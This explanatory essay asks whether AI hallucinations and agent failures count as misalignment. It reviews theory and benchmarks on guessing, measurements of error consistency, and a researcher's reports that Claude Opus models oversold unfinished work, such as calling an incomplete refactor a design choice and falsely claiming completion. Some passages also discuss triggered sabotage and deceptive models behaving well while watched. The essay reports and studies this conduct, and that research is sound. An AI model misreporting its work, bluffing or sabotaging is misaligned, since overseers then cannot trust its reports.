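Under all but the broadest definitions, a system isn't misaligned just because it doesn't know a stranger's birthday. Answering anyway is harder to excuse, because the user had asked the model to say "I don't know" in that case and it could have done so. Whether this makes the answer an alignment failure depends on why the model guessed and whether it could tell that it was guessing.

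### Why models lack facts

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved that pre-training would lead to errors even if every statement in the training data were true, so false statements in the data can't fully explain hallucination.

Their proof connects writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. We count its verdict as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and as "invalid" otherwise. The theorem is

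err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model writes an error, err_iiv is its error rate on the test ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements above the threshold occur in the training data with how often they occur in the model's writing.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the test. A false statement that the model wrongly classifies as valid counts for 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, at least twice as much. The model can also misclassify valid statements by giving them too little probability. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to everything below the threshold is about right, so most of the probability missing from those valid statements must go to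 errors.

For example, a person's birthday could be any of 365 dates, of which 1 is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. It is right about the 364 false dates but wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, which is close to the 99.726% (364/365) error rate of random guessing.

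A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be badly calibrated and bad at predicting text. Pre-training works against poor calibration because, as Kalai and colleagues show, rescaling some of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions whenever δ, their measure of miscalibration, is above zero.

The theorem also helps explain why models rarely misspell words but often get obscure dates wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, while birthdays are arbitrary. For such facts, the hallucination rate after pre-training should be no lower than roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

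This relies on a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many others the birdwatcher hasn't seen. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably never appear. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on a birthday missing from the data. The missing birthdays can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, and no training method could anticipate the draw.

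The full bound subtracts a few corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of examples. With sr at 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the bound for birthdays is about 18%. With a million examples it falls to about 8%, so the bound is close to 20% only when there is a great deal of data.

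Some hallucinations happen because the model lacks a skill rather than a fact. For example, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. The model receives text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. A related model that reasons step by step spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Hallucinating for lack of a fact or a skill doesn't involve a wrong goal.

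A system that lacks an answer doesn't have to give a false one either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers with a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" whenever neither could supply the answer.

### Why models guess

Developers train models further after pre-training, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think it persists because the usual tests reward guessing.

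Suppose a model is 30% confident in its best answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and the model should abstain. In general, when a wrong answer loses L points, guessing scores better than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L).

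| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to guess | Value of a guess at 30% confidence | Value of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it less credit than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so a model that bluffs has an advantage over an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't.

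OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the *Nature* version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They also told the models to make their best guess, since only correct answers would earn credit.

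| Model and conditions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, OpenAI's figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, *Nature* | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, *Nature* | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place o4-mini ahead in both ordinary comparisons, even though it gave roughly three or more times as many wrong answers. The bottom row matters most for classifying the failure, because a single instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from about 21% to about 77% without changing its knowledge. How often a model hallucinates therefore depends heavily on propensity as well as knowledge.

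The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini had chosen sensibly when to abstain. Once told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred but got only about 6 more right, a success rate of roughly 9%. On the questions it had answered without being told to guess, it was right 43% of the time. (This is a rough comparison, because the model may have changed some of its earlier answers.)

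### Telling the model what mistakes cost

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess or abstain accordingly. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a remedy for hallucination in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy with no stated rule: ordinary / with remedy | Score with a stated penalty of 1: ordinary / with remedy |
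|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The remedy reduced errors in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, so a company that cared about accuracy scores would have a reason not to adopt it. When the scoring penalized wrong answers, the remedy improved every score.

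Stating the penalty helped even without the remedy. With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was left out of the question and 0.18 when it was included. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. So these models can adjust how much they guess when they are told the penalty for a mistake.

But the models didn't adjust enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Bad incentives in the test can't fully explain this, because the prompt set out the right ones. Training may have left the models with a habit of guessing, or they may have been poor judges of how likely they were to be right.

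### Hallucination rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, shows how much models still differ. Its hallucination rate is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the benchmark, with 79% of answers correct. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. It knows more than any other model tested but often answers when it doesn't know. A model can also know less and still rarely hallucinate. The much smaller LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of only 8%. OpenAI made a similar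 point in 2025, noting that a model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how reliable its answers are.

Newer models don't always guess less. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's guessing rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. But Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 and guessed more, attempting 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Claude Opus 5's guessing rate rose by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, although its overall result on the benchmark improved.

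The incentives have begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now scores accuracy and avoiding hallucination separately in the company's main index, so a model can earn some credit for abstaining, though accuracy still has twice the weight.

### Can models tell when they are guessing?

In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, Ozy Brennan says that AI systems show different neural patterns when lying and when telling the truth, and that the patterns related to lying activate when they hallucinate. If so, hallucination would look much more like deceit than ignorance.

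The research that Kalai and colleagues review supports the weaker claim that a model often has some sign that its answer may be wrong. Both a model's internal activity and its replies to questions about its own confidence carry information about how accurate and how uncertain its answers are. The research doesn't show that this sign is the same one that accompanies lying.

Being uncertain is different from lying. A model that names a date with 30% confidence may consider that date likelier than any other, in which case it misrepresents its confidence but doesn't state something it believes is false. To test Brennan's claim, researchers would need to find a pattern that appears when a model knowingly says something false, then check whether it also appears in hallucinations but not in sincere mistakes.

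There is better evidence that models initially represent their own uncertainty to some degree. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so options it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Later training can weaken this calibration. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, most models had calibration errors above 70% when Kalai and colleagues examined the leaderboard.

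Calibration is different from avoiding hallucination, however. A model is perfectly calibrated if it gets every question wrong and reports 0% confidence each time. If it instead got every question right while still reporting 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible calibration.

*Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of missing facts by using arithmetic puzzles, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Each model tried every puzzle several times, and a puzzle counted as unsolvable for that model if the model solved it in no more than half of its attempts. Without special instructions, the models almost never gave up.

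The team then told the models to admit when a puzzle was beyond them. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 20% of responses were still answers to unsolvable puzzles, while 3.4% were refusals of solvable ones. It was overconfident about six times as often as it was overcautious. (The definition is a little harsh, since a model that solves a puzzle 40% of the time has some reason to try it.)

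On the hardest puzzles, Qwen refused only about 30% of those it couldn't solve and also refused about 10% of those it could. This suggests that it answered too readily and was also bad at telling which puzzles it could solve. If its only fault had been answering too readily, it would rarely have refused a puzzle it could solve.

One of the failures looks more like bluffing. DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from the numbers 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. It eventually gave an expression that equals 0.6 and claimed it equals 0.3. A model can check arithmetic by reasoning, which it can't do with a fact like a stranger's birthday.

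Guan and colleagues also changed the incentives directly by training two smaller Qwen models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The models never refused on their own, so they couldn't discover that refusing was better than being wrong. The team therefore rewrote failed attempts as refusals and added them to the training. Among the puzzles Qwen3-14B failed to solve, the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing fell from 78.6% to 1.0% after training. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 65.5% to 7.0%. Both models still solved about as many puzzles as before.

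This is more direct evidence for the role of incentives than the leaderboard comparisons, because the researchers changed the rewards. But it doesn't show whether the models could already recognise a hopeless puzzle or learned to during the training.

### What the explanations disagree about

Brennan calls hallucination misalignment because training rewards "shamelessly guessing" and models could say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues describe it as a statistical error that persists because tests are badly designed. The two accounts agree about most of the facts, including that models guess because guessing scores well. Kalai and colleagues also describe their ideal model, which signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, as "aligned", and complain that most evaluations are not. They blame the tests, while Brennan blames what the model learned, but a bad test can cause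 a model to learn the wrong thing.

A different explanation is that models are poor at metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge. On this view, models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognising what they don't know. If they can't tell their true answers from their false ones, better incentives will make them withhold some true answers along with the false ones.

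Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them it is 96% confident and gets 48 right. On the other 50 it is 50% confident and gets 25 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it can avoid 25 of its 27 errors only by also withholding 25 correct answers. Making the model more honest wouldn't help it choose which of those 50 questions to answer. It could, however, answer them all and say that it is only 50% confident in each answer, which would be honest and still useful. Proponents of the metacognition account favour this solution, and count an error as a hallucination only if it comes without a suitable warning.

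The metacognition account and Brennan differ on how well models can separate what they know from what they don't, and researchers can measure this. The ability seems to vary. GPT-5-mini did fairly well, though it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer. Qwen3-32B did much worse on hard puzzles.

A hallucination is therefore an honest mistake if the model has no usable sign that it is about to be wrong. But if the model has such a sign, can act on it and knows that the user wants to be told, it could have done better in the sense that Jan Leike's test requires, and it is reasonable to call the false answer an alignment failure. A benchmark that counts every hallucination as misalignment includes honest mistakes in the count.

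Whether a false answer is an alignment failure also depends on what the user wants. When a prompt told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess at every question, most of its answers were false, but it did what it was asked to do. The same answers would have been a failure if the user had asked it to give a date only when it knew the date.

Most users don't say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on the situation, since a made-up meaning for an acronym usually matters less than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A model that guesses at both may be trying to do what its user wants but have misjudged what that is, like Paul Christiano's apple-buyer.

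That excuse doesn't apply to DeepSeek-V3, because its instructions were explicit. It is less clear whether the model could detect that it was guessing the birthday. Anyone who saw its three different dates together could tell they were guesses, but the model produced each one separately. The remedy of answering twice gives a model access to this evidence. It doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as it might with a popular misconception learned from its training data.

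## Can repeated trials tell a wrong goal from unreliability?

Running a system repeatedly and comparing its failures might help to tell a wrong goal from unreliability. A system that is pursuing a goal should keep reaching the same outcome, as the CoinRun agent did when it always ran to the right. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, which showed that it was guessing. If it had given the same wrong date three times, a false belief or some reason to prefer that date would have seemed more likely than a guess.

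Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement, in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They divide a system's average squared error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right answer. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

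error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right answer is 0. A system that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A system that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has no bias, because its answers average 0. Each answer is 3 away from the target, so its squared error is also 9, but its error-incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues associate the first pattern with misalignment and the second with a "hot mess", a system whose actions don't further any goal.

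Now add a system that always answers 3 because it can't do the sum.

| System | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3, because it aims to inflate the figure | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Always answers 3, because it can't do the sum | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Answers 3 or −3 equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Answers 3 three times in four, otherwise −3 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 9 | 0.75 |

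The top two rows are identical, and no number of further trials would tell them apart. Scattered errors are some evidence against a steady wrong goal, but consistent errors do little to show that there is one.

Consistency here also means only that a system repeats its error on the same question. The score for a set of questions is the sum of the variances divided by the total error. A model with a hundred unrelated misconceptions would score 0 if it repeated each one every time, even though its errors had no common purpose.

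### Scoring choices and code

Most tasks don't have numerical answers. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers treat an answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option, and compare it with a list that gives the correct option 100%. For their main results, they measure the difference between the two lists with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. They found similar patterns with the Brier score, which uses squared distances.

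Under the Brier version, a system that picks at random among four options has an error-incoherence of only 0.5, because its average answer is spread evenly over the options and is still far from the right one. A saboteur that knows the answer and picks one of the three wrong options at random has an error-incoherence of a third, so a third of its error counts as variance even though it fails on purpose every time. A commenter on the paper similarly argued that an expert player would look incoherent in games where the best strategy is to be unpredictable.

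For programming, the team used SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix a real software bug, and recorded which automated tests the repaired code passed in each of 30 runs. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is p. Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that another run would pass a test that the model has just failed. This gives a way to answer Jan Leike's question of whether the system could have done better, using the crudest form of elicitation, trying again. A test the model never passes contributes only bias, whether the model can't write the code or has learned to do something else.

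### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. These models were current in summer 2025 but are now well behind the best systems. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each, so some of the variation comes from changes in the prompt as well as from chance.

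The clearest result is that a model's errors were less consistent on questions that took it more reasoning or more actions on average. This held across the models and kinds of task the team tested. The relationship was almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

The safety results are a little weaker. For the multiple-choice version, the team showed only question sets with noticeable trends. In an open-ended version, for which they showed every set, answers also varied more after longer reasoning, with a few exceptions. In the most striking example, a question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample, but the team chose that question because it was among the most variable.

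Model size had no such regular effect. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were, if anything, less consistent, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar split, while Meta's Llama 3 models didn't become less consistent with size on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

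The team also trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking many small steps downhill. As the models got larger, they came closer to the bottom, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

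The variance in this experiment, however, comes from using 4,096 different starting points, not from repeating trials from the same one. The models always chose the most probable next symbol, so running one twice from the same point would have given the same result. Suppose a model always stopped exactly halfway to the bottom. Because the starting points surround the target, its errors would roughly cancel out, giving it almost no bias and an error-incoherence close to 1, even though it failed in the same way every time.

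When the team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. In the bottom row of the table above, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 6.75 to 0.75 and the total error from 9 to 3. Averaging would not reduce the error of the systems that always answer 3. It also doesn't help much with agents, because their actions are often impossible to undo. If one run deletes a user's files, they stay deleted whatever eight other runs would have done.

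### Can't or won't

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal. They compare such failures to industrial accidents. In an example from their blog post, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The most detailed criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), by RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong. Its central objection is that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a propensity. The smallest optimiser-imitating models missed the bottom of the bowl because they couldn't follow the path to it, and nothing suggests that they had a propensity to end up somewhere else. As models grow, their bias may shrink simply because they become more able. If so, the experiment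 provides little evidence about a highly capable system that has learned the wrong goal. This is the problem with the two matching rows, and it seems decisive against reading bias as misalignment.

Hägele and colleagues do divide bias further, though along a different line:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first term is the gap between the model's average behaviour and what its training rewarded. The second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what its designers intended. A sycophantic model that has learned exactly what its raters liked would have a large second term and a small first one. The team believes the second term was negligible in its tasks, where the correct answer is what the designers wanted. But it worries that this term would dominate in very capable systems with badly chosen training objectives, so it advises putting relatively more research into reward hacking.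 Neither term distinguishes a model that lacks the ability to do a task from one that has the ability but doesn't use it.

RobertM also objects to the paper's emphasis on "several settings" in which larger models were more incoherent. RobertM reads most of the experiments as showing that consistency stayed the same or improved with size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell in four of the five difficulty groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. RobertM thought the other upward trends looked like noise.

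Another of RobertM's examples is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost exactly 1, but it is nearly always right. Should anyone be reassured that such a model won't pursue goals contrary to their interests? One of the paper's authors replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal the model pursued would vary from run to run.

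That reply works only if the variance comes from chance. A model that passes a coding test 99 times in 100 scores 0.99, whether the remaining failure is a slip or deliberate sabotage. If something in the prompt triggers the sabotage, it would look like bias in trials that always contain the trigger and like variance in trials that sometimes contain the trigger, and trials that never contain the trigger would miss it. The same author argued that a deceptive system would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome people don't want, but RobertM was worried about systems that behave well while people are measuring them.

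A comment on RobertM's post gives a better argument for the test. A system that is very good at planning but has the wrong goal should be able to work out the best action for that goal and take it every time, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures in capable systems would count against Nate Soares's prediction that capabilities will carry over to new domains much better than alignment does. The commenter thought the present results were extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems right, but was glad somebody had found a way to study the question.

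### What the revision changed

One of the authors conceded to RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion. The paper measured whether a model makes the same errors each time it attempts a task, not how few errors it makes or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. An agent that skillfully pursued a different wrong goal in each run would have highly incoherent errors by this measure, even though its behavior in any single run would look orderly. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems.

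The revised paper therefore uses the term "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also changed the blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and calls the results "a piece of evidence" instead of "evidence". The post now adds that the method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals. These changes make the claims more accurate, but the post still treats an error-incoherence of 0 as analogous to misalignment, so it still puts the system that can't do the sum in the wrong category.

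### Does longer reasoning scatter the answers?

Models reason longer about harder questions and also make more mistakes on them. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those shorter and longer than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. They found the same on SWE-bench when they divided runs by the number of actions.

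Errors can become less consistent without becoming more common. Suppose a model passes, on average, one of two tests. Its error-incoherence is 0 if it always passes one and never the other, and 0.5 if it passes each of them half the time.

Another LessWrong user accepted the correlation but suggested that it comes from the questions rather than the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, but a long one can make any of them look plausible. Short attempts would then agree with each other and long ones would vary, whichever model was answering. The experiment can't rule this out, because it compares attempts that happened to be short or long. A model may also reason for longer on the attempts where it has become confused.

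In the paper's experiments, accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when models had a larger reasoning budget, a setting that developers offer to customers. If longer reasoning itself made answers less consistent, a larger budget should have increased incoherence. Long reasoning therefore looks more like a symptom of trouble than its cause. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies don't publish how these budgets work, and a larger budget may also give a model more chances to correct itself.

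### Three suggested causes

Even when errors are scattered, it would help to know why. Another LessWrong post proposes that what Hägele and colleagues call incoherence mixes three failures. It suggests interventions to identify two of them, and attributes any incoherence that remains after both to the third. All three are easiest to see in a coding assistant that deletes results its user needed.

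| Proposed cause | What happened | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | The user said at the start to keep the March results, but hours later the instruction no longer affects what the assistant does | Repeat the instruction just before the deletion |
| Failure to seek information | A file nearby lists the results to keep, and the assistant never opened it | Give the assistant an explicit way to ask or check before it deletes anything |
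| Wrong values | The assistant took account of everything relevant and deleted the results anyway | None; this is the diagnosis if the other two interventions fail |

The post predicts that lost context explains most of the incoherence, especially in long runs, and that few failures will remain after both interventions. It reports no results. Its author later planned to write evaluations for the first two causes, but nobody appears to have published the tests.

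These experiments would be worth running, because they change one thing at a time and don't require anyone to know what the assistant is trying to do. The third diagnosis is weak, because an assistant that doesn't realise a command deletes files would also fail after both interventions, and the scheme would classify this as a failure of values. A reminder may also do more than restore lost information. It tells the assistant that the user cares about these particular files, which might change the behaviour of an assistant that had remembered the instruction but given it little weight.

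Wrong values are also an unlikely cause of scattered errors. If an assistant consistently valued a tidy folder above its user's wishes, it would delete the files every time, and the failure would count as bias. Its values would add variance only in special cases, such as when two of them conflicted and it chose between them at random.

Failure to seek information is harder to classify. A reader of the post suggested that it could be a simple lack of capability, but is also a matter of due care. When someone does serious damage because they didn't bother to check, we call it recklessness and consider it a character flaw.

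### Agents that drift

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, also uses repeated trials, but to separate unreliability from a lack of skill. Lee analysed records from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 practical tasks three times. The tasks involve software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops, and average about 20 rounds of tool use. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65% failed every time, and 22.5% had both successes and failures.

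Lee concentrates on these mixed pairs because neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why one run worked and another didn't. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. Lee then scored how closely each run kept to that list by dividing the number of tools found in both the list and the run by the number found in either. If the list is "search, read, edit, save" and a run used "search, read, edit, email", they share three tools out of five, for a score of 0.6.

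Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task, a statistically solid but small difference. In about 40% of the mixed pairs, the successful runs did not stay closer to the list than the failed ones. The gap was undetectable in the first half of a run and became clear only near the end, so Lee argues that agents gradually drift away from a workable approach rather than failing because of one bad early decision.

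Lee also found that drift made further drift more likely. After a call to a tool that wasn't on the list, the chance that the next call would also be off the list rose by about 23 percentage points from a baseline of 18%. But this may be partly because agents tend to use a tool several times in a row. The effect was almost as large in runs that succeeded (21 points) as in runs that failed (25 points).

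The gap may also appear late because agents try unusual tools to rescue runs that have already gone wrong for some other reason. The drift would then be a result of the failure. Lee acknowledges that the data can't rule out a hidden factor that affects both tool use and success, and proposes an experiment that would intervene partway through a run. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes the restarted runs would keep to the list as closely as successful runs do.

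Three runs are also too few to sort the pairs accurately. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all three runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), and Lee's scheme would then record a capability gap even though the model can sometimes do the task.

Lee's counts imply that when a run failed, another run by the same model on the same task succeeded only about 10% of the time. By the measure for coding tests, that is an error-incoherence of about 0.1, so about nine tenths of the error would be bias. This estimate pools strong and weak models and counts only whether the whole task succeeded. Hägele and colleagues would associate such consistent errors with misalignment, while Lee attributes them to a lack of capability.

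Lee's reading is much more plausible for most of these failures, because the best model in the data completed only 38.6% of its attempts and there is no sign that models were competently doing something else when they failed. But a model that reliably gamed one of the tasks would fail it all three times and be counted in the same 65%. To find such a case, somebody would have to examine those runs, or change the task and see whether the failure changed too.

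## How should misleading reports and reckless actions by AI agents be classified?

Pass and failure counts can't show whether an agent gamed a task or made an honest mistake, so someone has to examine what the agent did. In 2026 researchers did this for two kinds of failure that are hard to classify: coding agents reporting unfinished work as finished, and Claude models attacking real computer systems while stating that the systems were simulated.

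### Work that only looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, described misleading reports by AI agents in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. The models oversold their work, played down problems, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and sometimes cheated without making this clear. These problems were worst on tasks that are hard to check.

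In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one job and work on another while it waits. The program also had to be interruptible at various points. The model wrote a plan covering both changes, then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code.

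The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility", which makes it sound like a design decision. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, the model replied that it hadn't. Greenblatt then explicitly told it to remove the old versions. It did part of the job and again didn't mention the rest.

Greenblatt calls these models misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense", but doesn't think they have coherent goals of their own or are sabotaging anyone's work. He attributes their behavior to "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to make work look successful, driven by a jumble of habits that scored well in training. If a grader can't tell skipped work from finished work, training will reward both. In the refactoring case, training may also have penalized the model for changing existing tests or making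 them fail, which would have made leaving the old code in place the safe choice. This makes Opus much like Codex, which wrote worse code than it could but showed no sign of a rival goal.

### Could the model tell that its work was bad?

Greenblatt is unsure whether some of these behaviours come from poor alignment or poor ability, and describes the refactoring case as a mixture of the two. Either could explain several of the others.

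| What the model does | As a lack of ability | As misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a hard requirement with an easier one | It doesn't understand why the requirement matters | It doesn't check, because it got away with this in training |
| Shows a user some data without mentioning an obvious flaw | It doesn't notice the flaw until someone asks | It has learned not to draw attention to problems |
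| Avoids testing whether the whole program works | It has poor judgement about testing software | It has learned that failed tests bring low rewards |
| Gives a bad excuse for stopping early | It believes the excuse | It is looking for a way to stop |

A reader of the Redwood Research essay asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The reader said that a model would ideally say when it lacks a capability, but that knowing this is itself a capability that today's models largely lack.

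Greenblatt's best evidence on this point is that the models usually admit the gap as soon as somebody asks. In the most convincing example, which takes hardly any judgement to interpret, a model ran a script to set up some new machines, the script printed errors, and the model reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model knew that the script had failed. The flawed data is a weaker example, because the question may have made the model look for flaws for the first time.

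A question can also suggest its own answer. Greenblatt mentions that models sometimes take "please look for issues" to mean that there is an issue, and a model that confesses whenever a user sounds doubtful would also confess to gaps in finished work. A tester could check for this by asking the same question about finished jobs. Suppose a model says "no, I didn't finish" after 90 of 100 unfinished jobs. If it says the same after 10 of 100 finished jobs, it can tell finished work from unfinished work. If it says so after 85 of them, its confessions provide almost no evidence that a job is unfinished.

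A model that was merely bad at judging its work should sometimes report failures that hadn't happened, but Greenblatt virtually never saw a model express doubt about the quality of its own work. Training has probably biased the reports towards good news. That doesn't show that the model knows a given report is wrong, since an overconfident student also overrates their work without realizing it.

To stop models from quitting early, Greenblatt required them to output a sentence like "I have thoroughly completed the task" before exiting. Models sometimes output it when it was false. Greenblatt calls this clearly a lie, but also reports never having seen an Anthropic model lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Both remarks can be true if the model treated the sentence as a required step for exiting and not as a claim about its work.

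The unfinished code and the report about it are best judged separately. The conversion may have been too hard for Opus 4.5, but the model could have reported that it was incomplete, since it did so when asked. It is therefore reasonable to call the report an alignment failure, even if the code was a failure of skill and the model did not intend to deceive anyone.

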